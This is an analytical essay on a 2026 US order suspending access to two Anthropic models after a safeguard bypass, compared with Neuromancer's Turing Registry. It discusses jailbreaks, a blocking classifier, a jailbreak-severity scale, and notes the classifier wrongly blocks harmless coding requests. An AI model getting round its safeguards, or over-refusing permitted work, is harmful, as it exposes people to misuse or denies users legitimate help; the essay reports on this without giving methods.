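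That doesn't fully answer the officials' worry. Underneath its safeguards, Fable has the same abilities as Mythos, and one harmless bypass may be a sign that worse ones exist. Anthropic itself wrote on the day of the order, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), that somebody will probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But the company adds that no developer can yet prevent this, and that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would therefore halt nearly all new releases.

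### The terms of return

Company staff and officials met almost every day. On 26 June Lutnick let Mythos 5, but not Fable, return to a list of approved organisations, which Bove puts at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Their foreign employees could use it too. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) described the original order as part of an "ad hoc regulatory regime". That regime already extended beyond Anthropic. Also on 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of partners the government had approved, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, says OpenAI limited the release at the government's request and delayed the full launch. Sam Altman complained mildly that the process wasn't optimal.

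Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement altogether on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks in the two models and deal with them, tell the government about any malicious use, and work with officials on how to release these models and future ones. Lutnick kept the right to bring the requirement back if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises.

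Anthropic had also trained a new *classifier*, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks dangerous requests. The company says it stops the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases. Blocked requests go to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The new classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often.

The company also promised the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas important to national security, so officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It is also drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft would score a jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little work it needs, and how easy it is to find. If Anthropic's description of the Amazon technique is accurate, the technique would score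 close to zero on the first measure. A scale like this would give officials a standard to apply, which Gibson's Registry lacks, though it measures weaknesses in a model's safeguards rather than the model's intelligence.

Anthropic has a strong reason to show officials its next model before releasing it, even though it calls the standard it wants to develop "voluntary". It lost its best product on a Friday afternoon and knows that could happen again. Bove points out that it was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The result is fairly close to the preclearance that the executive order had disclaimed, although no law requires it.

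### Whether using a model is exporting it

The order's legal basis was shaky. Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling one company that it needs a licence for something. The Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to firms that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says the difficulty is that nobody shipped anything. Under American rules, a company makes a "deemed export" when it releases controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States. A Fable user sends a question and gets an answer, but never sees the model's weights.

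The department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The rules on deemed exports also exclude object code, even though an engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The government's best reply is that a rival can distill a model by asking it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The essay argues that the reply is weak, because if the possibility of laborious extraction doesn't make sharing object code an export, it is hard to see why it should make a chat with Fable an export. Access to the weights by Anthropic's foreign employees is a clearer case. The government might have had a stronger case if it had kept the Biden rule, which would have put model weights on the list of controlled goods.

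Lutnick also cited a clause that allows temporary controls on emerging technologies, which an expert told Reuters the department had never used before. In a letter on 18 June, members of Congress asked whether he had first carried out the consultation that the clause requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law didn't require them to, S&P Global (2026) reports. A lawsuit was also filed on 23 June, but the department withdrew the order a week later.

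### A limit on users

Some people saw the order as a cap on AI. The blogger Palmer compares it to a speed limit in *Did we just hit the first AI "speed limit"?*. He recalls that in 1896 the police gave the world's first speeding ticket to a man doing 8 miles an hour, and suggests that the public may never get a model better than the ones the government had just withdrawn. He admits that this may look silly in a few years. Fable came back in less than three weeks.

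His comparison is wrong about the rule as well as its duration. A speed limit applies to every driver, whereas Lutnick's letter applied only to foreigners. On 13 June an American engineer at Anthropic could lawfully have used Fable, while a Canadian colleague on a work visa could not. A capability cap would have barred both of them from using the model and Anthropic from training it.

The way the models came back shows the same thing. Mythos has the same underlying model as Fable but fewer safeguards. Under a cap, neither could have returned, and under a rule about dangerous products, Fable should have returned first. Instead, the government released Mythos first, to users it trusted. The letter also named only two models, so Anthropic could have immediately trained a far more capable successor without violating its wording.

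An access rule can still have some of the effects of a cap. If officials refused every licence, and companies could not separate foreign users from American ones, nobody outside the laboratory would get the model, and developers would have less reason to pay for the next one. But the model would still exist, and its developer, the government and approved firms would be the most likely to have it.

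### Pesce's two halves of the Registry

Pesce begins his essay with two passages from the hotel-room arrest. He writes that the Registry might have seemed like the furthest science fiction in 1984, and argues that both halves of it have since appeared within a span of seven days. He counts the export order as the police half, because a state used its power against a model already on sale. The regulatory half came at the G7 summit in France, where he says Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind put forward the first proposals for an American-led coalition to govern frontier models. Pesce thinks a crisis commonly brings the police before the register, the reverse of the order one would expect.

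Pesce describes the G7 meeting as closed and names no source for what happened in it. Reuters had reported that Amodei and Lutnick were both due to attend the summit, and a photograph in Reddie (2026), *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*, shows Lutnick there on 17 June. Neither the report nor the photograph confirms that anyone proposed a coalition. Even if Pesce's account is accurate, two company executives suggesting an idea is far from governments signing a treaty, so the regulatory half of his comparison is much less well supported than the police half.

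He predicts from these events a register of AIs and a second register of people licensed to use them, with a state deciding which users may have which models. Models would fall into three tiers. Small models that can run on a phone, such as Google's Gemma 4, would be unregulated, though much more intelligent systems would test them to make sure they were no smarter than they seemed. More capable models would be regulated, and the most capable would be restricted.

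Pesce expects the tiers to be hard to keep separate. A good harness, or a "Ralph" loop that repeatedly sends an AI back to the same task, might make Gemma 4 nearly as capable as a model in the regulated tier. Developers can also combine models. OpenRouter, which sells access to many models, had just announced Fusion, a method that beat Fable 5's evaluation results by combining Fable 5 with GPT-5.5. Pesce thinks combinations of permitted models will probably produce results that belong in the restricted tier. Regulators might then discourage or even ban such techniques. Nearly every systematic use of AI would need official approval, the rules would keep changing, and compliance could cost many businesses more than AI saves them.

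Three months later, GPT-6 Astra's two scores on the same puzzles supported Pesce's claim about harnesses. Fusion is weaker evidence because one of its two models was Fable, the restricted model. It shows that a restricted model can improve with help, but Pesce needed an example in which two unrestricted models together match a restricted one.

He has a better case on compliance costs. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to check their sales software, internal tools and automated agents for anything that might pass a request to either model. The order covered only two models, but if its controls had stayed in place, a firm might have had to check whether a foreign contractor could reach Fable through a program that used it.

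A ban on techniques like Fusion would also be closer to Gibson's novel than the export order was. Case is charged with conspiracy to augment an artificial intelligence, and that charge would fit quite well if two people planned a clever harness together.

### Yegge's forecast

Pesce bases his view of where this leads on the software engineer Steve Yegge, who published *The Flat Curve Society* on 19 June. Yegge predicts that governments will control AI like nuclear weapons within two or three generations of models. Most of America's 500 largest companies would either get nothing better than this year's classes of model or limit anything better to a few supervised staff. Nuclear weapons are scarce because enriched uranium is hard to get, and he expects the supply chain to limit AI in the same way. China would guard its own systems as closely as the United States would. If China took the lead,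 it would hold the power instead, but the world would otherwise look much the same.

Yegge's comparison with uranium works for building new models, which takes a great many chips. It works less well for existing models, because a thief can copy their weights, which isn't possible with uranium. CIA director John Ratcliffe made a similar comparison, likening the most advanced models to nuclear weapons on 30 June, the day his government lifted its controls on two of them.

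Yegge's forecast is about models that nobody has built yet, so it is too early to judge. But the events of June are weak evidence for it. He took the withdrawal of Fable as a first sign of permanent control, while the White House was saying it wanted the model back on general release.

Yegge's forecast also fits poorly with how Pesce uses it. Yegge expects every government to restrict access on its own, whereas Gibson's Registry works through treaties and Pesce's G7 proposals call for a coalition. Yegge also expects states and their chosen companies to keep the most intelligent machines for themselves, while Gibson's agents try to ensure that nobody has them.

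### The comparison, element by element

| Element | Gibson's Registry | The Fable 5 order |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Lists AIs by number, with their owners | No list of AIs, but a list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5 |
| Cap | AIs may be only so intelligent | None |
| Trigger | An AI tries to make itself smarter | People find a way round a model's safeguards |
| Treaty | Gives agents power across borders | None: American law, applied to foreigners everywhere |
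| Armed agents | Three, who arrest Case at gunpoint | None: a letter that threatens penalties |
| Destruction | Turing wipes the AI | None: Anthropic keeps the weights and restores the model |
| Who must answer | The AI, at a trial, and its human accomplice | The company, which complies |

The two cases have almost nothing in common. The largest difference is what prompted the authorities to act. Officials feared what people might do with Fable, as they might fear the misuse of a missile or an encryption program, and nobody accused the model itself of wanting or attempting anything. Michele fears what Wintermute might become, and she would be just as afraid if all its users were loyal citizens.

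The list of approved organisations is the nearest thing to a register, and it resembles the second of Pesce's two registers, the one for users. Neuromancer has nothing similar, since nobody in the novel needs a licence to talk to an AI.

The real and fictional regimes also differ on company liability, where the real government was stricter. Lutnick dealt directly with the model's owner, which could obey within hours because it still controlled every copy. Some European lawmakers called this American power a "kill switch", but it depends on the company obeying orders, which it will do because it has offices, employees and a planned share sale.

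The two regimes do look alike in how much officials could decide for themselves. Roland boasts of this flexibility, and Harmonious Discourse's *The Captured Exception* (2026) objects to it in Lutnick's letter, without mentioning Gibson. It draws on the legal philosopher Lon Fuller, who held that commands fail as law if they aren't general, if nobody can obey them, or if officials keep them secret or don't apply them as announced. The essay finds all four failures in the letter. It adds that the export statute shields such decisions from much of the usual court review.

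The first two charges are strong, since the letter named one company and only became public through reporters. The third is fair, because Anthropic could obey only by doing far more than the letter asked. The fourth is weaker, because the executive order had not changed the department's existing powers. The essay also concedes the government's best argument, taken from John Locke, that when a fire is spreading through a city, somebody has to be able to pull down a house without waiting for a statute. Even Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

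### The accord, the Force and the dialogue

Three more steps followed in the autumn. On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed a White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) describes it as a promise by the companies to police themselves. The accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. An auditor who can look inside a company would be useful to a regulator of Gibson's kind, who otherwise has to wait for unusual patents to appear. But the accord sets no ceiling on intelligence, and although it is broader than the export order, it has much less force.

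On 4 October, Trump named Jay Clayton to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The name sounds more like the Turing Police than any other official name of 2026. The comparison would hold if the Force could enter a laboratory, block a model or order its deletion, but most of those powers would require a law from Congress. Under an intelligence chief, the Force could equally monitor foreign AI programmes or help American companies stay ahead of them.

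The nearest thing to a treaty is an arrangement the United States announced on 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports the American name for it, while China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two governments also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, which might have been useful after the attack on Hugging Face. Their next exchange is due by November. The same two countries would lead the coalition in MIRI's draft agreement, but so far neither has agreed to let the other's inspectors in.

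### Britain's accidental ban

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, made the boldest claim of the autumn when he said that his country had in effect banned superintelligence. Unlike the American measures, such a ban would limit what may exist, so it is the closest in form to Gibson's cap, though also the least convincing.

John Buyers, a lawyer at CMS, told Breese that Narayan overstated the law when he said that copyright made it illegal to train a frontier language model in Britain. Developers may train on material they own or have licensed. If they use other people's work without permission, the owners can sue them, but doing so is unlikely to be a crime. A rich company could therefore train on the work anyway and pay any damages. No British court has properly tested whether such training infringes copyright. Getty Images accused Stability AI of copying its pictures to train an image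 generator, but dropped that part of the case because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

A copyright rule would also target the wrong systems, banning a weak chatbot trained on pirated novels while allowing a superintelligence trained on licensed text or on data its developer had made. Gregor Schmid, a lawyer at Taylor Wessing, adds that superintelligence isn't a defined legal concept, so even a prosecutor who wanted to enforce the ban would have no legal definition to cite.

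The other half of Narayan's argument is that Britain lacks electricity and data centres, but his own government is trying to change that. He put Britain's capacity at about 1.4 gigawatts and said he wanted considerably more by the end of the decade, so that the country could build its own AI. Officials had already estimated 1.6 gigawatts in 2024, and expect between 3.3 and 6.3 by 2030. If the shortage is what bans superintelligence in Britain, the ban will weaken as capacity grows, though nobody knows how much capacity a superintelligence would need.
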